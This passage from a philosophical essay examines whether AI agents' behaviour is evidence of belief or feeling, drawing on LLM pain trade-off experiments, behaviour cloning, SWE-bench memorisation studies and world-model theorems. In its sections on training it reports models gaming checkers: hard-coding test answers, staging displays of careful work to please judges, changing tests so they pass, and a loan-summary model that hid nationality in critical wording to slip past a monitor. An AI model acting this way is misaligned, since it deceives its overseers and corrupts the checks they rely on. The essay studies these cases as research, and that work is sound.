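LaMDA's plea and the answer about Sacramento are both statements, and choices may be harder to fake. Animal researchers rely on a marker based on choices, the motivational trade-off, in which an animal gives up something it values to avoid an unpleasant stimulus, but only once the stimulus is severe enough. Keeling, Street and colleagues, including Birch, adapted it for language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) to avoid depending on what models say about themselves.

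The prompt described a game in which the model would choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. The goal was to get as many points as possible, but choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain, rated from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst pain imaginable. The researchers ran each version 50 times on each of nine models. In a control version without pain or pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time.

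Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the three points when the pain was slight and mostly settled for fewer once it passed a certain level. Each additional point of pain multiplied the odds of taking the three points by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.2 for GPT-4o. Three other models became less likely to take the three points as the pain increased, but without a clear switch. Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 and Claude 3 Opus avoided the pain at every level.

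Another version described the pain's intensity in words instead of numbers. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus usually refused to play when threatened with extremely intense pain, explaining that it would not encourage self-harm even hypothetically, yet it seldom refused when the pain was excruciating. Keeling and colleagues suggest that these models had not registered the intended order of the words, and that models that always avoided pain may have done so because developers had trained them to be harmless.

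In another version of the game, the researchers promised pleasure as a reward for choosing 2. GPT-4o and Command R+ gave up a point when the promised pleasure was great enough, as did GPT-4o mini on the verbal scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had responded sharply to pain, almost always took the three points. Across the pain and pleasure versions, four of the nine models made a clear trade-off on at least one scale.

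We would expect a switch at a threshold both from a creature that feels pain and weighs it against other things and from a model that predicts human choices. People write a great deal about what they would endure and for what reward, and a model trained on such text could infer that a person would accept slight pain for an extra point but not agony. Keeling and colleagues describe this possibility as a moderately deflationary view, on which the models represent how strongly pain motivates people and use these representations when a task calls for subtle mimicry, but the prospect of pain does not motivate the models. The models' choices in the game are also compatible with the alternative view that these representations do motivate them.

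Keeling and colleagues regard any inference about sentience from the game as weaker than one from an animal's behaviour, and they did not present the game as a test that could settle whether a model is sentient. Researchers apply a real stimulus, such as an electric shock, in animal experiments, whereas the models in the game were only told in writing that pain would follow, and they replied with a digit.

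None of the nine models is current, so the thresholds are of historical interest. They are still hard to interpret, because the difficulty does not depend on how capable the models were. Testing choices instead of statements prevents a model from passing by repeating what people say about pain, but the model can still pass by predicting what people would do. Agents raise the same problem. A command that opens a file has a real effect on a computer, but it is also text that the model learned to produce, partly from records of people's work.

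### Deception, imitation, memorisation and proxies

Gaming does not require deception, which is trying to make someone believe something false. In Schwitzgebel and Pober's example of deception, a person raises three fingers, the sign of a certain club, to trick the club's doorkeeper. The robotic patient is not trying to do anything, and its designers don't want to convince doctors that it is in pain. An agent that deceived its observers would probably need beliefs about what they would conclude from its actions, so evidence that an agent was deceiving people about its beliefs would also be evidence that it had beliefs.

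Imitation alone is not gaming. If one person crosses a stream by stepping on the same stones as the person in front, she imitates him, but she does not mimic him in Schwitzgebel and Pober's sense, because she does it to keep her feet dry and not to get a reaction from anyone. Her steps are still good evidence that she believes the stones will hold her, since she would presumably step somewhere else if she saw one wobble. Similarly, an agent that learned to search for bugs from programmers' records might have acquired the ability to form beliefs about where a bug is. To establish that it is gaming a marker, one would have to show that it would search in the same way without the belief, and not only that it learned from people.

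The gaming problem is wider than mimicry in that a receiver's reaction doesn't have to explain the search. Someone who wants a working program may not care whether the agent looked for the bug as a human programmer would, which makes it hard to say who the receiver is. But if the agent would reproduce the search from human data with or without a belief, the search is poor evidence of belief even if no receiver influenced it.

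Memorisation is the easiest of these to detect. Andrews and Birch imagine a user who asks for an advertisement for a soldering iron and instead gets a complaint that the model does not want to write boring text, is anxious and miserable, and wants to convince the user that it is sentient. They wrote out the complaint in full and pointed out that their essay would soon be in the training data of some language models. If a model later produced the same words, the obvious explanation would be memorisation, and an investigator could look for the passage in the data. But a model could also produce many similar complaints that nobody had written before, so checking that an output is new rules out memorisation but not gaming. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner's test goes further by keeping the system away from human discussions of consciousness.

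A proxy is something measurable that developers train a system to maximise in place of what they want. Passing tests served as a proxy for correct repairs in KAT-Coder's training data, where some attempts passed with hard-coded answers. People often call this gaming the test, but no evidence of belief is lost, because a hard-coded answer is not a marker of belief. LaMDA's plea, by contrast, was poor evidence of fear even though the model was doing what its designers had trained it to do, which was to produce what a person might write. The imagined system that maximises satisfaction scores both exploits a proxy and gives poor evidence of feeling, because it shows signs of feeling in order to raise its score, without necessarily giving people what they need.

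### How much evidence is left

The likelihood ratio makes it possible to say how much a marker loses. In the earlier example of an animal, the marker had a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and raised the probability of the belief from 0.2 to about 0.69. Now suppose that the observer is watching a language-model agent that could have learned the marker from human data, and would show it with probability 0.8 even without the belief. The other figures stay the same. The ratio is now

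$$\frac{P(M \mid B)}{P(M \mid \neg B)} = \frac{0.9}{0.8} = 1.125.$$

Multiplying the initial odds of 0.25 by 1.125 gives about 0.281, so

$$P(B \mid M) = \frac{0.281}{1.281} \approx 0.22.$$

Before seeing the marker, the observer put the probability that the agent had the belief at 0.2, and seeing it has hardly changed that estimate. The agent may have behaved exactly as the animal did. The two cases differ only in how often the observer would expect this behaviour from a system without the belief, so it can be reasonable to draw different conclusions from the same test.

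More markers would help, but it would take 19 independent markers with a ratio of 1.125 to match the evidence from one marker with a ratio of 9. The markers are also unlikely to be independent, because an agent that learned one of them from human text without having the belief probably learned others the same way. The absence of a marker is more informative here than its presence. If the agent doesn't show it, the ratio is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and the probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.11.

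The figure of 0.8 assumes that gaming is likely. Andrews and Birch write in one place that a marker can no longer serve as evidence when gaming occurs, and in another that it loses its value when it is susceptible to gaming. These are different claims, because a system might be able to game a marker without doing so. Let $g$ be the observer's probability that an agent without the belief would game the marker. Suppose that an agent that games it shows it as often as a believer would, with probability 0.9, and that one that does not game it shows it with probability 0.1. Then

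$$P(M \mid \neg B) = 0.9g + 0.1(1 - g).$$

This gives 0.8 if $g$ is 0.875. If the observer thinks gaming is as likely as not, it gives 0.5, and the marker raises the probability of the belief from 0.2 to about 0.31. The ratio falls to 1, and the marker provides no evidence, only if $g$ is 1. The possibility of gaming is therefore a reason to trust the marker less, but how much less depends on how likely the agent is to game it.

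Birch also considers a case in which a flawless display counts against the state. A system that really had the state might express it imperfectly, or be distracted by it, while a system that had only learned the expected signs would have nothing to disturb its performance. Suppose that a system with the state gives a flawless display with probability 0.5, and one without it does so with probability 0.8. The ratio is 0.625, the odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.156, and

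$$P(B \mid M) = \frac{0.156}{1.156} \approx 0.14.$$

Here $B$ stands for having the state and $M$ for the flawless display. Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument only removes a reason for attributing the state, which would leave the probability at 0.2. In Birch's case, the display is a reason to think the state is absent. With the same figures, a flawed display would raise the probability to about 0.38. But a flawed display is evidence for the state only as long as systems have not learned that people find flaws convincing, which people also write about.

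## How copying human actions can produce belief-like behaviour without belief

Programmers look for a bug where they believe it is. An agent that learns from records of their searches might learn to form such beliefs, or only to copy the order of their actions. Behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to predict a demonstrator's next action, favours neither outcome if both predict the recorded actions equally well.

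### What the objective rewards

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, write the objective as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i^e \mid \tilde{o}_i).$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives each possible action a probability, which depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$. In each of the $N$ recorded examples, $\tilde{o}_i$ is the recorded part of what the demonstrator had recently observed, and $a_i^e$ is what the demonstrator then did. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible, as measured by the sum of their log probabilities. A recorded action adds −0.69 to the sum if the policy gave it a probability of 0.5, and −4.6 if the probability was 0.01. A policy that gave every recorded action a probability of 1 would score 0.

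This formula includes neither success at the task nor the demonstrator's reasons. Suppose three programmers open the settings file after reading the same log. One believes the fault is there, another always starts with the settings, and the third opens it by mistake. Training on any of these examples makes the policy more likely to open the settings file after reading that log.

### A demonstrator who knows more than the recording shows

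Suppose an engineer has maintained a program for years. It crashes, and the error log lists the routine for reading dates. She remembers that a colleague changed the date format in the settings last week, so she opens the settings file and repairs it without needing to search. A recording of her work contains the log and her two actions, but not her memory of the change.

Now suppose that developers train an agent on many recordings of engineers who knew this much about their programs. Whenever the log named the date routine, the fault was in the settings in 70 per cent of cases and in the routine itself in the other 30 per cent. The engineers always went straight to the right file. If $k$ stands for the location of the fault, which the engineer knew and the agent can't see, the best prediction of her action is

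$$P(a \mid o) = \sum_k P(a \mid o, k)\, P(k \mid o).$$

The agent should therefore give the settings file a probability of 0.7 and the date routine 0.3. Its average score per example is then $0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.61$.

An engineer without the memory would probably have searched the project before opening anything. If the agent searched first in half of its attempts, it would give each recorded action half as much probability, and its average score would drop to $-0.61 + \ln 0.5 \approx -1.30$. Cloning thus trains the agent not to search, even though someone in its position ought to.

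The developers then give the agent a project it has never seen, and it goes straight to a file. This would be good evidence that an engineer had a belief about where the fault is, because engineers who have no idea usually look around first. But the agent goes straight to a file whether or not it has any information about the program, so its directness has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence of such a belief. The agent may prefer the settings because it learned that date errors often start there. That could be a belief too, but about programs in general rather than this one.

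The agent's next action can strengthen the illusion of belief. In the recordings, engineers who opened the settings file had always found the fault there, so they edited it next. Once the agent has opened the settings file, that action becomes part of the context from which it predicts, and the most probable next action is an edit. If it had happened to open the date routine instead, it would have edited that. Either sequence would look like conviction to an observer. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed errors of this sort in 2021 and called them auto-suggestive delusions. The file's contents might indicate that the fault is elsewhere, but these recordings contain no example of an engineer who opened the wrong file and moved on.

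Some real training data have similar gaps. For example, daVinci-Dev's pull requests leave out wrong turns, and some KAT-Coder trajectories conceal a hint. Other recordings, such as ByteDance's of novices, show people who start out ignorant. A model trained to clone both kinds of recording tends to go straight to a file in some contexts and search in others. Familiar names in a project could be enough to distinguish these contexts.

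### Two failures from the time before language-model agents

In the engineer's case, the recording leaves out the cause of her action, but an imitator can also go wrong when the recording shows the cause, if something else predicts the action better. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which two neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. For the second, the dashboard is covered. The human driver brakes for a pedestrian, but a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the first network can predict most of the braking from the light. When that network drives by itself, it doesn't brake for pedestrians, because it brakes only if the light is already on and the light comes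 on only when it brakes.

The car was an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, a network that could see the previous action predicted unseen demonstrations better than one that could not, but it played worse. They found the same pattern in an earlier study of simulated driving, where a network that received the car's recent path as well as the current scene predicted the demonstrator better but had almost twice as many collisions.

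Wen and colleagues focused on the most common version of the problem, in which the misleading clue is the demonstrator's own last action. In their example, a driver brakes at a red light, keeps braking, and accelerates once the light turns green. The rule "do whatever you did a moment ago" predicts every action in this recording except the switch to accelerating, so a car that followed it would never leave the junction.

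To test for this, they cloned experts at six simulated robot-control tasks, then trained another network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict this way than the expert's. For a hopping robot, the prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of the error for the expert. In a task with a running robot, some clones never started moving.

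A copycat of this kind can seem to have settled beliefs. In the two-box experiments with chimpanzees, it would have kept to its first choice and been right whenever the stronger clue came first. Causal confusion could mislead an observer in a similar way. Programmers often add print statements to a file they suspect has a bug, so an agent trained on their work could learn to edit whichever file contains print statements. On ordinary projects, it would seem to believe that the bug was in that file. Someone could test for this by adding print statements to a file without a bug and checking whether the agent edits it.

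The agents in both papers are now dated. They were networks that learned narrow tasks, such as a game or a gait, from much less varied examples than a language model's. But *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as a common problem, and uses records of where people were looking to try to reduce it in cloned agents. Wen and colleagues expected copycat behaviour where a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can easily recover the earlier ones. A language-model agent meets the second condition, because its context contains its previous commands. However, varied training should make a crude rule such as "repeat the last command" less useful, because the rule would fail in many of the examples. The recent experiments on coding agents mostly concern another shortcut, in which an agent remembers a well-known project instead of inspecting it.

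### Naming the faulty file without seeing the project

For several years, the standard test of coding agents was SWE-bench, in which they try to resolve real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks checked by hand. The projects are popular, so their code, issues and fixes are likely to be in the training data.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models could not see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the official fix changed. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right on 76 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks come from projects with about 760 Python files on average, so random guessing would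 almost never succeed.

Some issues reveal the answer by quoting a path or an import statement (27 per cent of those in SWE-bench Verified do), so Liang and colleagues also calculated the results without them. The ranges below come from their charts and cover all ten models.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, issues without a path or import |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 50–70% |
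| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 245 | 46–56% | 31–47% |

The paper's text gives 50 to 68 per cent for the newer issues and at most 53 per cent for the other projects, which doesn't match the charts. The general pattern is the same in both.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised particular issues and become attuned to the 12 projects. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. On issues that don't give the path away, o3's accuracy was 70 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, 50 per cent for newer issues from the same projects and 47 per cent for the other projects. Most of its advantage therefore disappeared on newer issues from the same projects.

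They also tested whether models had memorised the fixes themselves. They gave eight models only the lines before a passage that the official fix had changed, and the models reproduced at least one such passage exactly in 12 to 32 per cent of the tasks. Some of these passages may have been short enough to guess. In another test, they deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked the models to write them. Up to 35 per cent of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the official version on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 18 per cent on the newer issues.

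This assumes that the sets of tasks are about equally hard, but the newer issues may be harder to locate. The models may also have seen some of the newer issues in training, because these are newer than the original SWE-bench collection but not necessarily newer than a given model's training data. That would make the effect of memory look smaller than it is. Finally, the models only had to answer a question, whereas an agent that can inspect the project might remember a path and still check whether it is right.

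A larger problem is that relying on memory doesn't rule out having a belief. The engineer who went straight to the settings file was relying on memory, and she had a belief if anyone does. The results show that an agent can open the right file first without having worked out from the log where the fault is, but not that it has no belief about where the fault is. To find out whether it has one, we would want to know what the agent does when its memory no longer fits the project.

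### What agents do when their memory stops helping

Newer models have also memorised some of these tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced details found only in the original fix or task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the official fix, so its questions could have leaked details, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the test does not show how often agents use what they have memorised.

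One task from Django, a framework for building websites, had tests that required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had gained this parameter around version 4.1 and that the code it was working on might be slightly older. An observer who saw only the finished edit might have credited the agent with unusual insight into the issue. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, the agent combined its memory of the project's later history with the version of the code it could see. This looks more like using a belief than reciting a fix, but the belief did not come from the evidence the observer would have assumed.

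Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to make such memories useless by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. A program between the agent and the project translated the names of files, classes and functions in both directions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The researchers also reworded the issues, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug in an equivalent form. They kept a rearranged or rewritten version only if the bug was still there and everything that had worked before still worked.

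All four models the researchers tested solved fewer tasks in disguised projects. GPT-5.4-mini went from 46.8 to 35.6 per cent, GPT-5.1 from 44.6 to 36.2 per cent, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8 to 66.8 per cent. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell furthest, from 56.7 to 42.3 per cent, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked data. Rewording the issues made little or no difference, while new names alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points.

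The agents also took more actions in the disguised projects. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 19.8 actions per task instead of 11.3, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 99.8 instead of 46.2. Both models used more than 80 per cent of the additional actions to explore the project and only a small part to edit and test. In one Django task, the agent had originally searched for a familiar pattern in the right folder and found the faulty code almost at once. In the disguised project, it listed the files, searched the code and the tests, and built a small example to reproduce the problem. It made the same repair, but took 217 actions instead of 37.

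The new names could slow down even a programmer who had never heard of Django, because `LedgerSuite` describes a set of database queries less clearly than `QuerySet` does. Chen and colleagues checked for this by disguising 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27 per cent) with or without the disguise, and took only 8 per cent more actions with it. This suggests that the disguise harms performance mainly by removing familiarity. But a loss in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so a larger set would have made the comparison more convincing.

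*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports a harsher result from a task in which agents had to update a program for a new version of Pydantic, a library that checks data. A twin of this task changed every name in the library's interface, so nothing a model remembered about Pydantic was useful. Seven models attempted the twin in a total of 70 trials, and 66 of these ended with exactly the same 24 of the 79 tests passing. If each agent had worked out the unfamiliar interface for itself, their results would probably have varied more.

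These experiments count against the simplest version of the imitator, which would open a file just as confidently in a disguised Django as in the real one. The Django agent searched when it no longer recognised the names, as an engineer without the relevant memory would. But the difference between the two runs could have come from the training data, which contain both experts who went straight to the fault and newcomers who had to search. The disguise shows that the agent's first, efficient run depended on recognising Django, but not what guided the search in the second run.

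### Whether good prediction requires modelling beliefs

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that surface clues are often not enough to predict text. The discussion so far has assumed that they always are. The people who wrote the training text had beliefs and goals that influenced what they wrote. A model that only has to predict the text can therefore do better by inferring the writer's beliefs from the earlier part of a document and using them to predict the rest.

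Suppose two programmers post the same error log on a forum. One mentions that the program worked until she changed the settings, and she will open the settings file. The other is wrongly convinced that the date routine is broken, and will open that. A model that uses only the log, or only the fault's true location, must give both programmers the same probabilities. To predict both well, a model has to use what each post reveals about its writer's beliefs. In the formula for the engineer's action, $k$ would now stand for where the programmer believes the fault is, which may be the wrong location.

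Andreas illustrated this with a small network that he trained on statements by invented authors who disagreed about what was true. When he gave it the beginning of a document, it continued the text in line with the beliefs of the kind of author likely to have written it. Researchers have since found signs that larger models internally represent what the characters in a story believe.

de Haan and colleagues provide a more formal reason to expect something like this, along with a limit on it. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can predict an expert correctly in situations where someone has interfered with what the expert observes only if it has learned which observations really influence the expert. If somebody switches the brake light on by hand, the driver won't brake, and a policy that relies on the light will get this wrong. On undisturbed recordings the light is good enough.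 The pressure to model the real cause therefore depends on training examples in which the real cause and the convenient clue come apart. Human text contains plenty of people who were mistaken about common things, such as where they had left their keys, but probably far fewer who were mistaken about a particular function in a particular library. The theorem also concerns causes that the imitator can observe, like the pedestrian. It does not say that the policy must represent the driver's belief that there is a pedestrian.

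Some evidence suggests that coding agents learn more than a set of remembered actions. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* also tested agents on four invented migrations, so they could not have copied the repairs from any programmer. Without the rules, no model completed any of the migrations in 154 trials. With the rules in the prompt, 299 of 300 matched trials met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. The agents could have copied the capacity to read a set of rules and change a program accordingly, but that capacity at least involves being guided by information about the program at hand.

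An agent that models what programmers believe may still not believe it itself. A chess teacher who predicts that a pupil will lose her queen understands that the pupil thinks the queen is safe, but doesn't share that belief. In the same way, a language model that continues the second forum post will have the programmer open the date routine, even if it has enough information to tell that the settings are at fault. Its representation of a programmer who believes the routine is broken helps to produce this action, and that representation could be accurate even though the routine is fine.

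One possible answer is that an agent at work has no separate programmer to model. It is continuing a record of its own actions, and the "programmer" whose beliefs it infers has seen the same log and opened the same files. If the agent's representation of what this programmer believes changes with each file the agent reads, and together with the task determines which file it opens next, then that representation meets the definition of belief. There may be no further fact about whether the belief belongs to the agent or to the role it plays. This is a serious reply, but it works only if the role's beliefs follow the agent's own observations rather than what a typical programmer would think at that point.

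These two possibilities lead to different actions when the agent has learned something that a typical programmer in its position would not know. Suppose the agent has read a note, in a file that programmers seldom open, saying that the settings were changed last week. The log still names the date routine. An agent guided by its own information should go to the settings, whereas one that predicts what a typical programmer would do should go to the date routine.

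An agent could correctly model the well-informed engineer as someone who knows where the fault is, and so predict that she will go straight to a file, without knowing which file. If the agent acted on this model, it would copy her confidence without having the knowledge that justified it.

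## What training on task success changes

An agent that has copied an engineer's confidence will often fail once its own results count. Suppose developers reward the cloned agent from the earlier example for working repairs. Without searching the project, the best it can do is open the settings every time, which succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts. Suppose also that searching first succeeds in 95 per cent, and that the agent at first searches in one of every 20 attempts. In a simple form of training on task success, the developers keep only the successful attempts and train the agent to repeat them. Each round then multiplies the odds of a search by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. The agent searches in about 53 per cent of its attempts after ten rounds and about 96 per cent after 20.

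After training on task success, the agent searches because searching led to repairs, much as a dog learns to push a gate because the gate opens. This weakens the explanation that the agent is merely reproducing what programmers do, so Schwitzgebel and Pober don't count such models as pure mimics. Nor do they count models with built-in maps or calculators, whose function is to represent something rather than to resemble anyone.

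But a history of reward isn't enough to establish belief even in animals. A rat that learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing out of habit when it no longer wants the food, and an agent's search could be a habit of the same kind. An opposite view of reward is that training selects whatever the checker counts. If the checker rewards signs of careful inquiry, the agent will learn to produce those signs.

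### Testing the program or rating the work

Some checkers run the repaired program and record whether it works. Others are human or language-model judges who read a trajectory and rate how good it looks. Imagine an agent that opens three files, writes a thoughtful remark about each, and then edits the settings regardless of what the files contain. It repairs the program in 70 per cent of cases, the same rate as if it had edited the settings immediately. Training on test results therefore neither encourages nor discourages opening the files and remarking on them, so if the agent learned this habit from programmers, the habit could persist through any amount of such training.

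A judge who values thoroughness will favour the tour. If the judge approves 90 per cent of attempts that include one and 60 per cent of those that don't, each round multiplies the odds of a tour by 1.5. The empty tour would then spread faster than the real search did in the first example. It would also be mimicry in the full sense, with the judge as the receiver, since the agent shows signs of careful work because of how the judge responds to them. The receiver was harder to identify when the agent only had to produce a working program. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly argue that rewarding chatbots' answers for seeming human reinforces the mimicry.

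Tests are also imperfect checkers, because they examine only a small part of what a program does. Smith and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning might teach models to exploit either kind of checker, by looking convincing to a grading model or by changing tests so that they pass. Many developers combine the two, as the KwaiKAT team did when it scored passing trajectories for exploration and honesty. An observer may therefore not know which checker a given habit was meant to satisfy.

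Smith and colleagues discuss a case from 2025 in which a model satisfied its checkers without doing the task properly. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to summarise loan applications, and another copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The researchers had biased the invented data so that favouring applicants of certain nationalities earned a reward, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which avoided the monitor's penalty and still gave the second copy the information it needed to make the rewarded decisions.

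Such a summary from a loan officer would be evidence that the officer thought the applicant was a poor risk, but from this model it is mainly evidence of the applicant's nationality. It also doesn't show that the model believed anything about the monitor. The model could have planned to hide the information, or it could have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think the question needs further investigation. Reward is not evidence for either explanation, because both would produce the same summaries and get the same score.

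### Whether a strict enough examiner solves the problem

Developers can make their judges stricter. A developer who notices that an agent opens files without using them could have the judge check whether those files had any bearing on the agent's edit. The agent would then need a better imitation to keep its reward. Schwitzgebel and Pober describe similar arms races between mimics and the animals they deceive. They accept that, in the limit, a mimic could fool a god-like receiver only by acquiring the real feature. If that is right, passing a stricter judge is better evidence of belief.

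A 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block seems to refute this, but the machine it describes probably could not be trained. The machine, now called a Blockhead, stores a sensible response to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say. It would satisfy any examiner without working anything out. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that such a machine could never evolve. The obstacle to training one is the size of the table. If an agent issues 30 commands and each can return any of ten results, there are $10^{30}$ possible histories, and the table would need an entry for each. The training text of a large language model contains trillions of tokens, or about $10^{13}$. An agent that does well on a random sample of these histories must be using something far more compact than a table.

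Whether training produces a belief or only an imitation of one depends on what the examiner tests. Smith and colleagues mention a type of image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network, which has to tell generated pictures from real ones. As the second network gets stricter, the generator's faces become more convincing, but they still don't belong to real people, because a convincing picture of a person doesn't require the person to exist. Memory, Schwitzgebel and Pober's example, is different, because a system that has kept no trace of the morning can't reliably answer questions about it in the afternoon. The argument works when the examiner's questions can't be answered without the feature, and otherwise stricter testing only improves the imitation.

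An examiner could ask such questions about a bug by moving the fault, changing the log, and requesting a repair in one trial and a memo in the next. It is hard to see how an agent could succeed in every trial unless something inside it changed with the evidence about the fault and influenced both the repair and the memo. An agent needs much less to satisfy a judge who reads finished trajectories from ordinary projects. Schwitzgebel and Pober note that human receivers are far from god-like, and the same is true of the models developers use as judges.

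### What a general agent must contain

The world itself can be a strict examiner for an agent that has many different things to achieve in it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about such agents. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, people use the term "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a generator of video. In the theorem it means an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the true probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem has three main assumptions:

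- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the complete state of the environment, and always makes the same choice when it has the same history and the same goal.
- For every goal that consists of at most $n$ subgoals in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences, the agent succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would.

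From these it follows that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out a world model whose error is limited by

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose an action has its intended effect with probability 0.7, and an agent is at least 90 per cent as successful as possible, so $\delta$ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.22 if the agent can manage goals with 11 subgoals, and at most 0.07 if it can manage goals with 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate information.

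The proof relies on goals that the agent can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose that a command to restart a server works with probability 0.7. A tester tells the agent either to press a green button and then get at most $k$ successes in ten restarts, or to press a red button and then get more than $k$. An ideal agent chooses the option it is more likely to achieve. If $k$ is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65 per cent, so the agent presses red. If $k$ is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so it presses green. A tester who knew nothing about the server could conclude from these two choices that the command works with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More restarts would narrow the range. A less than ideal agent may press the wrong button when the two options are about equally likely, which makes the estimate less precise.

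Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the very next state can be optimal while its choices leave the environment's transition probabilities completely undetermined. The best policy for a single long-term task doesn't contain much information about the environment either, according to *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For an ordinary reward that depends on the state, the policy contains $\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment for each state, where $m$ is the number of available actions. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities.

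Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment of that size. Their agents violated the third assumption, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem has no condition about how the agent was trained, so it applies equally to an agent that learned entirely by copying, provided the agent is general enough. Training on reward makes that generality more likely, because an agent that practises on its own tasks finds out what its own actions do, whereas a clone sees only what followed from a demonstrator's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) suggests that it may be reasonable to assume that an agent has accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions in an environment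 where it was trained by reinforcement learning. The theorem gives some support to the strict-examiner argument, since no agent can keep succeeding at a wide enough range of goals without containing information about its environment.

### Why containing a model is not the same as believing

A Blockhead that stored the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. The information about the server would be spread across its table, and only the tester would combine it into the estimate of 0.7. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's policy encodes a model. They don't claim that the agent knows anything in a deeper sense or that it uses the model to plan, but a belief has to guide the agent's action.

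The model also describes the wrong thing. It covers how the environment works in general, such as how often a restart succeeds, while the agent's supposed belief in the error-log example was about a particular hidden fact, the location of the fault. In the theorem's original setting, the agent sees the complete state, so nothing is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes choose at random, as coding agents do. But the tester still reconstructs how the environment works, not which hidden state the agent believes the environment is in.

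Beliefs can also be false, but the theorem recovers what is actually true. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with an older one by the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if guided by a set of probabilities and values. Savage's approach allows for mistaken beliefs, but it can also assign beliefs to an agent that acts purely at random. Richens and colleagues can recover an agent's own, possibly mistaken, model if they assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. But someone who doubts that the agent has beliefs will not accept this assumption.

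In every version, the tester has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments. We can infer how effective the agent thinks the treatments are from the point at which it switches between them, but only if we know how much it values each outcome. Otherwise, the same switch could reflect different values. This is Bennett's problem again, and the theorem avoids it by assuming that the agent pursues the goals it is given. The loan model shows how risky that assumption would be in practice, because its reward encouraged behavior that someone reading its instructions would not have expected.

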